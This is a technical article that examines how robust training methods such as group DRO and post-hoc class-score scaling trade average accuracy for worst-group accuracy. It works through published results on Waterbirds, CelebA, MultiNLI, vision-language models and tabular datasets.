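Comparing models with the same regularization isolates the effect of changing the training objective. But a developer who wants to know how much robust training lowers average accuracy needs to compare against the ERM model with the highest average accuracy under any regularization, ideally chosen on validation data. Compared with that model, average accuracy is 0.7 points lower on Waterbirds and 2.3 points lower on CelebA for the strongly penalized group DRO models, and 1.4 points lower on MultiNLI for the early-stopped model.

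### From percentage points to mistakes

When accuracy is already high, a small drop can mean a large relative rise in errors. On CelebA, the default ERM model had an average accuracy of 94.8%, and the strongly penalized group DRO model had 93.5%. The group DRO model therefore made 25% more errors, with an error rate of 6.5% compared with 5.2%.

On the 19,962 test photographs, that is an increase from about 1,040 errors to about 1,300. Errors on the 180 blond men fell from 106 to 24, so errors on everyone else must have risen by about 340, or about four for each additional blond man the robust model labeled correctly.

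The drop in average accuracy on MultiNLI looks milder by the same calculation. Losing 1.4 points raises the error rate from 17.2% to 18.6%, which is only 8% more mistakes because the standard model already makes many.

### The last points cost the most

Group DRO can favor small groups even more strongly. To offset the larger drop from training to test accuracy on small groups, Sagawa and colleagues added a term to each group's training loss that depends on its size n_g:

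$$L_g^{\text{adj}}(\theta) = L_g(\theta) + C/\sqrt{n_g}$$

Here L_g is the average training loss on group g, and the constant C sets the strength of this "group adjustment". Group DRO then minimizes the highest adjusted loss. On Waterbirds, C = 2 gave the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. This setting adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore keeps reducing the small group's actual loss even after it has fallen below the large group's. With C = 4 the adjustment was too strong, and the small groups did better while the large ones did worse.

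The Waterbirds models now form a sequence in which each step toward higher worst-group accuracy costs more than the one before.

| Waterbirds model | Average | Worst group | Average points lost per worst-group point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | |
| Group DRO, standard | 97.4 | 76.9 | none |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 | 0.10 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and group adjustment | 93.7 | 90.5 | 0.49 |

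Average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points over the first 24.6 points of improvement in worst-group accuracy, but by 2.9 points over the last 5.9. This fits the curved frontier that theory predicts when a classifier can rely on a cue to varying degrees. On CelebA, the adjustment made little difference. Average accuracy fell by 0.1 points and worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points, which is equivalent to two more photographs classified correctly in that group.

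### The tuned comparison

Later papers mostly cite another experiment, in which Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties, stopping times and group adjustments. The experiment also included upweighting, which draws training examples from every group equally often.

| Dataset | Method | Average | Worst group | Average error rate relative to ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 97.0 | 63.7 | |
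| | Upweighting | 95.1 | 88.0 | 1.6 times |
| | Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 2.2 times |
| CelebA | ERM | 94.9 | 47.8 | |
| | Upweighting | 92.9 | 83.3 | 1.4 times |
| | Group DRO | 92.9 | 88.9 | 1.4 times |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 82.8 | 66.4 | |
| | Upweighting | 81.2 | 64.8 | 1.1 times |
| | Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 | 1.1 times |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds drop is five times the 0.7 points found earlier, because the search selected mostly models from the end of the sequence where average accuracy is lower.

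Upweighting can lower average accuracy without improving worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI it lowered both by 1.6 points. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it overemphasized the rare group, to the detriment of the others. On Waterbirds it was a reasonable compromise, with most of group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy and about half the loss in average accuracy.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

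Three recent papers report both average and worst-group accuracy for group DRO. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes NSF, a method that needs no group labels. NSF looks for training examples that lie closer to another class than to their own, treats them as a minority group, and adjusts the network's features and final layer to remove the difference. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained vision-language model to direct a classifier's attention to the bird in an image instead of the background. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tests several existing methods on very small datasets.

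Each arrow in the table runs from the ERM model to the robust one. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or not. Its groups are defined by the label and by mentions of identities such as "female" or "Muslim". "Natural mix" means the test set has roughly the same proportions as the original data.

| Study | Dataset and method | Average | Change | Worst group | Weights in the average |
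|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Waterbirds, group DRO | 97.3 → 93.5 | −3.8 | 72.6 → 91.4 | Probably training mix |
| | CelebA, group DRO | 95.6 → 92.9 | −2.7 | 47.2 → 88.9 | Natural mix |
| | MultiNLI, group DRO | 82.1 → 81.4 | −0.7 | 68.1 → 77.7 | Natural mix |
| | CivilComments, group DRO | 92.3 → 88.9 | −3.4 | 57.1 → 69.9 | Natural mix |
| | Waterbirds, NSF | 97.3 → 95.7 | −1.6 | 72.6 → 91.1 | Probably training mix |
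| | CelebA, NSF | 95.6 → 88.7 | −6.9 | 47.2 → 84.3 | Natural mix |
| | MultiNLI, NSF | 82.1 → 80.4 | −1.7 | 68.1 → 73.1 | Natural mix |
| | CivilComments, NSF | 92.3 → 87.2 | −5.1 | 57.1 → 79.5 | Natural mix |
| Liu and colleagues | Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.7 → 93.2 | +2.5 | 64.9 → 87.2 | Probably test mix |
| | Waterbirds, upweighting | 90.7 → 94.5 | +3.8 | 64.9 → 89.3 | Probably test mix |
| Delzer and Bender | Squares, group DRO | 51.1 → 61.3 | +10.2 | 1.8 → 50.3 | Equal weights |
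| | CelebA subset, group DRO | 76.2 → 77.2 | +1.0 | 40.6 → 43.0 | Equal weights |

Average accuracy falls in every row that uses the training mix or a natural mix, and rises in every row that gives rare groups more weight. On Waterbirds, the same method lowers average accuracy by 3.8 points in one paper and raises it by 2.5 in another. The background-only classifier helps explain this difference, because it would score 95.0% under training weights. An ERM model with an average of 90.7% either did worse than that classifier or, more likely, was scored on the test set, where backgrounds are evenly split.

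The same check raises a question about another NSF result. NSF lowered the Waterbirds average with ResNet-50, but Li and colleagues report that it raised the average from 90.8% to 96.3% with a vision transformer, a different kind of image network. Either the 90.8% ERM baseline was unusually weak or the average used different weights.

Their group DRO results on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI are almost certainly reprinted from Sagawa and colleagues, since they match the tuned results in that paper to the last digit. The ERM scores beside them come from different models. On MultiNLI the new ERM baseline is 0.7 points lower than the original, which halves the apparent loss of average accuracy from 1.4 points to 0.7.

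When ERM already does well on every group, robust training can also lower average accuracy by more than it raises worst-group accuracy. Li and colleagues reversed the CelebA task so that the classifier predicted gender, with hair color as the spurious feature. ERM scored 98.6% on average and 90.6% on the worst group. NSF raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered the average by 2.8, which tripled the average error rate. Average accuracy can also fall much further outside the standard benchmarks. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, group DRO's listed average is 10.9 points below ERM's.

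### A large cost behind a rising average

Delzer and Bender studied how robust methods perform when data are scarce. Most of their datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each rare group. They trained a ResNet-18 with ERM and then applied group DRO to the finished model. Equal-weight average accuracy rose in all nine settings, and worst-group accuracy rose in eight.

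They prefer the equal-weight average because a model can raise its ordinary accuracy by using the spurious feature. The equal-weight average is a sensible measure of robustness, but it can hide losses of accuracy on the common groups. In their Squares dataset, the task is to tell whether a small square is dark or bright. In one version, background brightness correctly predicts the label in 98% of the training images. The ERM model was nearly perfect on the two common groups and nearly always wrong on the two rare ones, so its average accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, was about 98%.

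After group DRO, the equal-weight average was 61.3%, so the four group accuracies add up to 245.2. The worst group scored 50.3%, so the two rare groups account for at least 100.6 of that total. This leaves at most 144.6 for the two common groups, an average of 72.3% each. Average accuracy under the training mix therefore fell by roughly 26 points or more, from about 98% to at most 72%, while the equal-weight average rose by 10.2 points.

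Most of this loss in average accuracy was avoidable. Delzer and Bender also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters images until the classifier changes its answer, then expands the training set with the altered images that expose a mistake. On Squares it reached an equal-weight average of 94.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 88.3%. By the same kind of calculation, its average under the training mix was at least 89%. But it had an advantage over group DRO, because a second model trained on balanced data supplied the correct labels for the altered images.

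Robust training can also add very little to worst-group accuracy when data are scarce. In a version of CelebA with eight blond men in the training set, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 40.6% to 43.0%, a difference of four photographs in the smallest test group, which has 165. Sagawa and colleagues had gained 41 points with 1,387 blond men in the training set.

### Vision-language models

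Most of the evidence so far comes from ResNet and BERT, which are small by current standards. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar trade-off in models that answer questions about images. They collected questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept those where a misleading feature seemed to be the cause. In one example, a model describes a person walking with ski poles as skiing. The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, covers 124 such features, each with one original question, called the anchor, and ten synthetic images.

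The researchers then fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on chosen examples, using standard fine-tuning, not group DRO. They tested both models on features that were absent from the fine-tuning data and on ordinary questions drawn at random from the same sources.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, anchors | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, anchors | Qwen, ordinary questions |
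|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Anchors | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Synthetic misleading images | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Synthetic and ordinary, mixed | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning on the synthetic images roughly doubled accuracy on the anchors but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 16.6 points for Llama and 14.0 for Qwen. Adding ordinary questions to the training data roughly halved these drops and kept 77% of Llama's gain and 69% of Qwen's. The anchor scores are noisy, with standard deviations of up to 9 points, because each test split has only about 25 anchors.

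The effect on average accuracy depends on how common misleading questions are. The purely synthetic fine-tuning would raise the average only if misleading questions made up more than about 30% of all questions for Llama and 24% for Qwen. GPT-4o answered 20% of the source questions wrongly, for any reason, and the researchers attributed only a small fraction of those errors to misleading features. On a natural mix of questions, average accuracy would therefore fall by nearly the full 14 to 17 points.

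Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models depend on shortcuts for their ordinary accuracy, so penalizing shortcuts hurts performance. But the loss might come partly from training on many artificial images of a narrow kind, since Qwen lost nothing on ordinary questions when the researchers fine-tuned it on the anchors, which are real images that also contain misleading features. The comparison doesn't rule out their explanation, because anchor fine-tuning used far fewer examples and helped much less.

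Changing the prompt did much less harm to accuracy on ordinary questions. When the researchers told the models to describe possible misleading features before answering, accuracy on the anchors rose by about 14 points for both Llama and Qwen. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 0.3 points for Llama and rose by 1.9 for Qwen. This method required no training, but its gains were much smaller than those from synthetic images.

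### Why published costs are hard to compare

Developers often choose training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which can make the measured loss in average accuracy too large or too small. The loss grows if this criterion selects a robust model that gives up a lot of average accuracy for a small gain on the worst group. The criterion can also hide some of the loss by selecting a baseline with lower average accuracy. In their tuned comparison, Sagawa and colleagues chose the stopping point of every model by worst-group accuracy, including the ERM models. The ERM model selected for CelebA had an average accuracy of 94.9%, although another of their ERM models had reached 95.8%. Group DRO's average accuracy was 2.0 points below the selected model's and 2.9 points below the other's.

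This kind of selection also needs enough validation examples from the rare groups. The Waterbirds validation set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. If it had the same proportions as the training set, it would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would then be noisier. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, a rare group has only two validation examples, so its validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They found that validation scores greatly overestimated test scores and sometimes led to the wrong choice of model.

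Some robust models have no published average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained a CelebA model with 64 groups, defined by hair color and five other attributes, to imitate a developer who doesn't know exactly which feature is spurious. One of the five, lipstick, was a proxy for gender, and the other four were distractions. The model scored 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when the groups were specified correctly. The researchers don't report its average accuracy, so we don't know how much protecting many loosely chosen groups lowers it.

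Which methods lose the least average accuracy also depends on the benchmark. Of the eight robust methods that Li and colleagues list for both Waterbirds and CelebA, NSF has the highest average on Waterbirds and the second lowest on CelebA, and uLA has the reverse. Some of this may come from mixing averages that weight the groups differently, but rankings by worst-group accuracy also change. NSF is third on Waterbirds, fifth on CelebA, fourth on MultiNLI and first on CivilComments, where it leads by more than 9 points.

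Liu and colleagues found even larger reversals when the test set contained groups that were missing from the training data. Their own method scored 2.8 points below group DRO on the worst group of the usual Waterbirds dataset. But on the hardest version of Spawrious, a set of dog pictures in which several classes share several backgrounds, it scored 79.9%, compared with 49.9% for group DRO and 50.7% for ERM. Group DRO protects against new mixtures of the training groups, so a developer who gives up average accuracy to use it gets no guarantee for groups absent from the training data.

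High worst-group scores on a familiar benchmark may also overstate how much robustness a method gains in exchange for average accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained and tested an ERM model on Waterbirds images with the backgrounds removed, and it scored 85.6% on the worst group. Several methods score higher with the backgrounds present, including group DRO at 87.2%, which Liu and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting to the benchmark. But a method could exceed 85.6% without overfitting, because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds and ERM therefore favors landbirds even without backgrounds. Methods that rebalance the groups correct for this, and a developer might also correct for it by rescaling the scores of a trained model.

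## Gains that come from moving the decision threshold

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. With two classes whose scores add up to one, it labels a photograph "blond" if the blond score is above 0.5. Lowering this threshold helps the classifier label more blond men correctly. They are the worst group in CelebA, so the change can raise worst-group accuracy without further training. An ordinary model with a different threshold may therefore achieve some of the improvement that papers credit to robust training.

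### One constant per class

Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, measured how large that part is. Their method multiplies each class score by a constant before comparing the scores:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; s_c\, f_c(x)$$

Here f_c(x) is the model's score for class c and s_c is the constant for that class. With two classes, only the ratio of the constants matters. If the non-blond constant is 1 and the blond constant is s, the threshold for "blond" moves from 0.5 to 1/(1+s), so s = 4 gives a threshold of 0.2.

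The procedure works on any trained model:

1. Compute the model's scores on a validation set with group labels.
2. Try 401 values of the constant, from about 1/17,000 to 17,000 in steps of 5%, and record average and worst-group accuracy for each.
3. Keep the constant that gives the highest value of whichever measure matters to the developer.
4. Use that constant on the test set.

Plotting the pairs from the second step gives a trade-off curve for a single trained model. With more than two classes, Seo and Han choose the constants one class at a time. On a face dataset with nine classes, this shortcut raised worst-group accuracy from 15.8% to 19.2%, while a search over all combinations reached 19.0%.

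### CelebA without retraining

On CelebA, scaling raised the worst-group accuracy of an ERM model from 34.5% to 82.8%, averaged over three runs of a ResNet-18. Group DRO reached 88.4% with the same kind of network, so scaling with a single constant achieved about 90% of group DRO's gain.

The same row of results lists an average accuracy of 95.8%, slightly above the unscaled model's 95.5%. Seo and Han chose a separate constant for each column, so this average was not achieved together with the worst-group gain. The constant that gives 95.8% maximizes average accuracy, and with it the worst-group accuracy is only 45.0%. Their appendix gives both accuracies for each constant. The constant that maximizes worst-group accuracy gives an average of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 82.1%, which differs slightly from the figure in the main results.

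| Model | Constants chosen for | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No scaling | 34.5 | 95.5 |
| | Average | 45.0 | 95.8 |
| | Worst group | 82.1 | 92.2 |
| Group DRO | No scaling | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| | Average | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| | Worst group | 89.7 | 93.7 |

Scaling lowered ERM's average accuracy by 3.3 points, while switching to group DRO lowered it by 2.3. When both models used their worst-group constants, group DRO was 7.6 points more accurate on the worst group and 1.5 points more accurate on average, so it did more than move a single threshold.

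The curves for ERM and group DRO cross, however. With the constants Seo and Han chose, group DRO's average accuracy never exceeded 93.9%, while ERM's reached 95.8%. ERM is therefore the better choice for a developer who needs an average of 95%, and group DRO for one who can accept 93%. Changing the threshold after training does not recover most of the average accuracy that group DRO lost.

Other robust methods look much weaker after the same scaling. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a second network with extra weight on the first one's mistakes. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.1% before scaling, more than 40 points above ERM's. After scaling, the two were level at 82.9% and 82.8%, so JTT's apparent advantage on this dataset came from the position of its threshold. Its highest average accuracy was only 90.3%. Class reweighting, which gives rare classes more weight in training, scored 70.6% on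 the worst group. Seo and Han found that this result lay on ERM's own curve, so a developer could have reached it without training a second model.

### Why men and women need different thresholds

Multiplying by a constant is the best possible correction when only the class shares matter. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, prove for a broad family of losses that the ideal scores have the form

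$$f_y(x) \;\propto\; \frac{g_y}{\pi_y}\, P(y\mid x)$$

where π_y is the share of class y in the training data and g_y is the weight that class should have. About 14.9% of CelebA's training photographs show blond people. Giving the two classes equal weight therefore moves the threshold for "blond" from 50% to 14.9%.

This is not enough when groups combine label and attribute. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) gives the rule that maximizes group-balanced accuracy. The rule divides each group's estimated probability by that group's share of the training data, adds up the results within each class, and chooses the class with the largest total. When a photograph makes the person's gender clear, the rule amounts to one threshold per gender. It labels a man blond if the probability exceeds 2.0%, which is the share of blond people among men, and a woman blond if it exceeds 24.2%. A single threshold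 has to compromise, because one low enough to find most blond men also mislabels many women as blond.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, had already proposed attribute-dependent thresholds. They found that a standard network's scores for rare groups were shifted by a fairly consistent amount, which a threshold chosen on validation data could offset. Their other correction keeps the network's features and retrains only the last layer, for example on data with fewer examples from the large groups. They report that such corrections were competitive with methods that change how the whole network is trained, and that with them larger networks could improve on both average and worst-group accuracy. They claim this only for "certain settings", where the network's features are good and the bias is in the last layer.

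Attribute-dependent thresholds require the attribute at prediction time, or a guess at it. Seo and Han tested two ways to avoid this requirement. The first groups the validation images into 20 clusters by their network features and finds a constant for each cluster. A test image gets the constant of the cluster it falls into. Clusters can roughly separate men from women, or land from water, without attribute labels at test time. On CelebA, this method raised ERM's worst-group accuracy to 87.2%, with an average accuracy of 91.5%.

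The second way trains a small model to recognize the attribute. With gender labels for the whole training set, ERM with separate constants for men and women scored 89.1% on the worst group and 93.1% on average, compared with 88.4% and 93.2% for group DRO. With labels for only 0.1% of the training photographs (about 163), the ERM method still scored 88.4% on the worst group and 92.4% on average. On CelebA, separate thresholds for men and women could therefore give this network nearly all the gains it got from group DRO.

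Fairness researchers use group-dependent thresholds for other goals. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) trains its scoring functions once, then sets the thresholds with a single parameter that controls how much accuracy to trade for a smaller disparity between groups. Because such rules use group membership explicitly, they can run into the legal limits that apply to separate models.

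### The area under the frontier

A curve is harder to rank than a number, so Seo and Han summarize each one by its "robust coverage". For every possible floor c on average accuracy, they take the highest worst-group accuracy that any constant achieves without going below the floor. Coverage is the mean of these values over all floors from 0 to 100%:

$$\text{coverage} = \int_0^1 \; \max_{s:\,A_{\text{avg}}(s)\,\ge\, c} A_{\text{worst}}(s)\; dc$$

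On CelebA, the area under the frontier between average and worst-group accuracy is 83.0 for ERM, 87.3 for group DRO and 77.3 for JTT.

Coverage accounts for a developer's ability to move the threshold, so it improves on comparing single points, but it barely reflects the loss in average accuracy. Connecting the two scaled ERM points in the table above (82.1% worst-group accuracy at an average of 92.2%, and 45.0% at 95.8%) with a straight line gives a coverage of 78.0. Of that, 75.7 comes from floors on average accuracy below 92.2%, where the constraint has no effect. If the model could keep 82.1% worst-group accuracy up to an average of 95.8%, the trade-off would disappear, yet coverage would rise only to 78.7. A single number also cannot show that the curves for ERM and group DRO cross.

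The published coverages are also somewhat optimistic. Since ERM's average accuracy never gets much above 96%, a coverage of 83.0 is possible only if some constant reaches at least 86.5% on the worst group. The constant chosen on validation data reached only 82.8%, so the coverage figure appears to use the best constants in hindsight. In separate results, "realized" coverage was 3.0 points lower than ordinary coverage for ERM on CelebA and 3.2 points lower for group DRO.

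### Finding blond men at the expense of precision

This example shows where accuracy is lost, using CelebA's real training counts (1,387 blond men and 66,874 non-blond men among 162,770 photographs) and invented rates. Suppose lowering the threshold for men raises the share of blond men the classifier identifies from 40% to 85%, and raises its error rate on non-blond men from 0.5% to 3.5%. The results for women don't change.

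| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men labeled "blond" | 555 | 1,179 |
| Blond men missed | 832 | 208 |
| Non-blond men labeled "blond" | 334 | 2,341 |
| Total errors on men | 1,167 | 2,549 |
| Precision of "blond" among men | 62% | 33% |

Moving the threshold adds about 1,380 errors, which lowers average accuracy by 0.85 points. Among men, precision, the share of "blond" labels that are correct, falls from 62% (555 of 889) to 33% (1,179 of 3,520).

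Worst-group accuracy does not reflect the drop in accuracy on non-blond men from 99.5% to 96.5%, because 96.5% is still far above the 85% for blond men. But there are 48 non-blond men for every blond man, so a 3.5% error rate among non-blond men produces more false "blond" labels than there are blond men.

Average accuracy and precision both fall because only 624 of the 2,630 men newly labeled "blond" (24%) are blond. If a model's scores match the true probabilities, lowering the threshold below 50% adds labels that are more likely to be wrong than right, and each one lowers the expected average accuracy. The new labels are also less likely to be correct than the earlier ones, which lowers precision.

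### Precision across trained models

In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues found that, across many training methods, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. They compute precision for each class over the whole test set and report the lowest value, so the CelebA figure covers women as well as men. They call the trade-off between accuracy and precision intrinsic and warn that it matters for uses such as medical diagnosis, where a model can find most of the patients in every group but raise many false alarms.

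Their tables also give the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which helps to show whether a gain comes from moving the threshold. With two classes, AUROC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. It depends only on how the cases are ranked, so moving a single threshold doesn't change it. Each arrow runs from ERM to group DRO.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-case precision | AUROC |
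|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 62.6 → 89.0 | 76.4 → 61.5 | 98.4 → 98.1 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 → 70.6 | 57.8 → 49.6 | 90.0 → 88.8 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 → 76.0 | 76.0 → 74.7 | 93.6 → 93.7 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 → 78.6 | 60.7 → 70.9 | 91.0 → 95.5 |

CelebA appears to be an example of a gain from moving the threshold. Combining the published precision and recall figures with the test counts shows that, from ERM to group DRO, false "blond" labels rise from about 750 to 1,600, while the number of blond people missed falls from about 235 to 110. AUROC hardly changes. MMD, which makes the network's features similar across groups, is at the other extreme. Its precision on CelebA was 90.1%, but it found only 24.4% of the worst group.

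A stable AUROC is consistent with a moved threshold but is not proof of one. Blond men make up only 7% of the blond people in the test set, so a model could rank men much better with little effect on the overall AUROC. The results with separate thresholds for men and women suggest that group DRO shifts men's scores relative to women's, which moving a single threshold cannot do.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy, precision and AUROC all rose under group DRO, so the trade-off does not hold for every pair of models. It holds strictly only when a developer moves the threshold on a fixed set of scores. The higher AUROC means that group DRO changed the ranking of the images, but the model may not have learned more about birds, because adding a fixed amount to the "waterbird" score of every image with a land background would also change the ranking.

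### What rescaling cannot repair

Rescaling cannot separate two images that have the same scores. Suppose a network gave blond and non-blond men the same distribution of blond scores. Any threshold that correctly labeled 85% of the blond men would then mislabel 85% of the non-blond men. A bird classifier that responds only to the background has the same problem, because its scores don't depend on the bird. Seo and Han acknowledge that their method does not teach a model better features. They add that existing robust training may often not do so either, and may mostly adjust predictions.

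Wei and colleagues prove a bound on the excess loss of their rescaling method. The bound has two terms. The first shrinks as the validation set grows. The second is proportional to the average gap between the model's scores and the true class probabilities, and more validation data does not reduce it.

A single set of class constants can reproduce more of group DRO's gain on some datasets than on others. These worst-group accuracies are from Seo and Han. FMoW is a collection of satellite images that a classifier must sort by land use.

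| Dataset | ERM | ERM, scaled | Group DRO | Share of group DRO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34.5 | 82.8 | 88.4 | 90% |
| CivilComments | 54.5 | 65.5 | 67.7 | 83% |
| Waterbirds | 76.3 | 81.6 | 88.0 | 45% |
| FMoW | 34.5 | 35.7 | 33.7 | No gain to reproduce |

CelebA has one rare group, so a shift toward "blond" mostly helps. Waterbirds has two rare groups that need opposite shifts, because a lower threshold for "waterbird" helps waterbirds on land but hurts landbirds on water. Giving each cluster of images its own constants avoided this conflict and raised worst-group accuracy to 89.3%, but it lowered average accuracy, weighted by the group proportions in the training data, from 97.2% to 94.1%. Using one set of constants for all images had left the average unchanged.

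Scaling gained only about one point on FMoW. Its groups are world regions, defined without the label, so a developer can't help the worst region by raising the score of a single class. The test images also come from later years than the validation images, so a constant that suits the validation scores may not suit the test scores.

Choosing the constants requires validation data with group labels. Training data can't be used instead if the network has memorized it, because no correction then seems necessary. Still, labeling a validation set takes much less work than labeling all the training data, which group DRO requires. With a tenth of CelebA's validation set, scaling reached 82.4% on the worst group. With 1%, about 200 photographs, the mean was 79.2%, but the standard deviation across runs was 10.3 points. A random sample of that size would contain about two blond men. The per-cluster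 version needs more data, and its score fell from 88.7% with the full validation set to 60.4% with 1% of it.

Other corrections made after training can do harm. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods that edit a pretrained model's features to remove a bias described by a language model. On UrbanCars, a car dataset with two misleading cues, a plain linear classifier scored 38.7% on the worst group, while the three edited versions scored between 3.2% and 11.3%. Overall accuracy also fell, so the editing did not trade average accuracy for robustness. All four scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 62, so the worst group is probably small, but a drop from 24 correct answers to 7 or fewer is too large to be noise. Editing features can destroy information that the classifier needs. Rescaling doesn't change the features, and a developer can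 undo it by setting the constants back to 1.

Differences in threshold can also make a method look worse than it is. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined a threshold optimizer that lost 13.3 points of worst-group accuracy over combinations of demographic attributes. It lost only 3.2 points of worst-group balanced accuracy, which averages a group's accuracy on positive and negative cases. The optimizer set thresholds to improve balanced accuracy, while the rival methods kept their defaults. Rankings by worst-group accuracy therefore partly reflect the models' thresholds, unless every threshold is tuned for the same goal.

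## Whether the two accuracies rise together across models

The comparisons so far mostly replace a standard model with a robust or rescaled version of it. Developers also choose among many models that differ in size, architecture and training settings. For them it matters whether models with higher average accuracy tend to have higher worst-group accuracy as well. The two can rise together across models even if robust training lowers average accuracy every time. In this invented example, it costs each of three networks 2 points:

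| Network | Average, standard | Worst group, standard | Average, robust | Worst group, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90 | 50 | 88 | 75 |
| Medium | 93 | 62 | 91 | 82 |
| Large | 96 | 74 | 94 | 88 |

Average and worst-group accuracy have a correlation of 1 among the three standard models, almost 1 among the three robust models, and only 0.26 across all six. A better network can achieve higher values of both, while robust training raises a given network's worst-group accuracy by lowering its average accuracy. A positive correlation across networks therefore doesn't mean that robust training leaves average accuracy unchanged.

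### How much of the correlation is arithmetic

Average accuracy includes the worst group, so the two measures would be correlated even if nothing else linked them. Let p be the worst group's share of the population and A_rest the average accuracy on everyone else:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = p\,A_{\text{worst}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose the same group is worst in every model, and A_worst and A_rest vary independently across models, with standard deviations σ_worst and σ_rest. The correlation between average and worst-group accuracy is then

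$$r = \frac{k}{\sqrt{1+k^2}} \qquad\text{where}\qquad k = \frac{p\,\sigma_{\text{worst}}}{(1-p)\,\sigma_{\text{rest}}}$$

| Worst group's share | Correlation if σ_worst = σ_rest | Correlation if σ_worst = 5 σ_rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.98 |

Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA, so their accuracy barely affects the average, and any sizable correlation between average and worst-group accuracy must come from how the models learn. With four groups of equal size, including the worst group in the average could by itself produce a correlation of 0.86 if accuracy varied much more across models on that group than on the others.

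### Evidence that the two rise together

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues popularized the idea that one accuracy predicts another. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on new examples like the training data and on examples from a changed source, such as photographs collected by other researchers. They plotted the two accuracies on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2). On most datasets, the models fell close to a straight line.

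One of those datasets, the FMoW satellite images sorted by land use, bears directly on worst-group accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained models on pictures taken between 2002 and 2013, then scored them on the worst-performing world region in pictures from 2016 to 2018. A straight line relating the two accuracies explained 98.4% of the variation among 162 models. Changing the training time, the settings or the amount of data moved models along the line but not off it.

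The Camelyon17 tissue images were an exception. Models that were about 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% in accuracy on images from a new hospital.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) ran the largest study of worst-group accuracy itself, *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*. They tested more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets (rows and columns instead of images or text). The tasks included predicting income, diabetes and course grades. Two yes-or-no attributes, usually race and sex, divided each dataset into four attribute-only groups.

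For each dataset and kind of model, Gardner and colleagues correlated overall accuracy with worst-group accuracy across configurations. The median correlation was 0.87. Some of this may be arithmetic, since overall accuracy includes the worst group's accuracy, and each of four groups makes up 25% of the data on average. The configurations also covered a wide range of learning rates and model sizes, and a poor configuration usually does badly on every group.

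The best models for both measures were often ensembles of decision trees, such as XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. These models did not use group labels and were not designed to protect any group, but XGBoost had significantly higher overall and worst-group accuracy than group DRO and a related robust method on three of the four largest datasets. Non-tree methods had higher worst-group accuracy than the trees on only two datasets, and neither difference was statistically significant. Trees also took much less computing time to tune. On the largest dataset, a full search of XGBoost settings took one day on a CPU, while a search for one robust method took 58 days of GPU time.

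This comparison varies both the training objective and the kind of model, because all the robust methods used neural networks, which tend to do worse than trees on tabular data. Group DRO needs a model that can be trained by gradient steps, so the researchers could not combine it with ordinary tree training. Their results show that a better kind of model can help the worst group more than a robust training objective does. They don't show how much average accuracy a robust objective would lose if the kind of model stayed the same. The study's three fairness methods used boosted trees, and plain trees also matched them, but these methods mostly aim to equalize error or prediction rates, not to raise the lowest accuracy.

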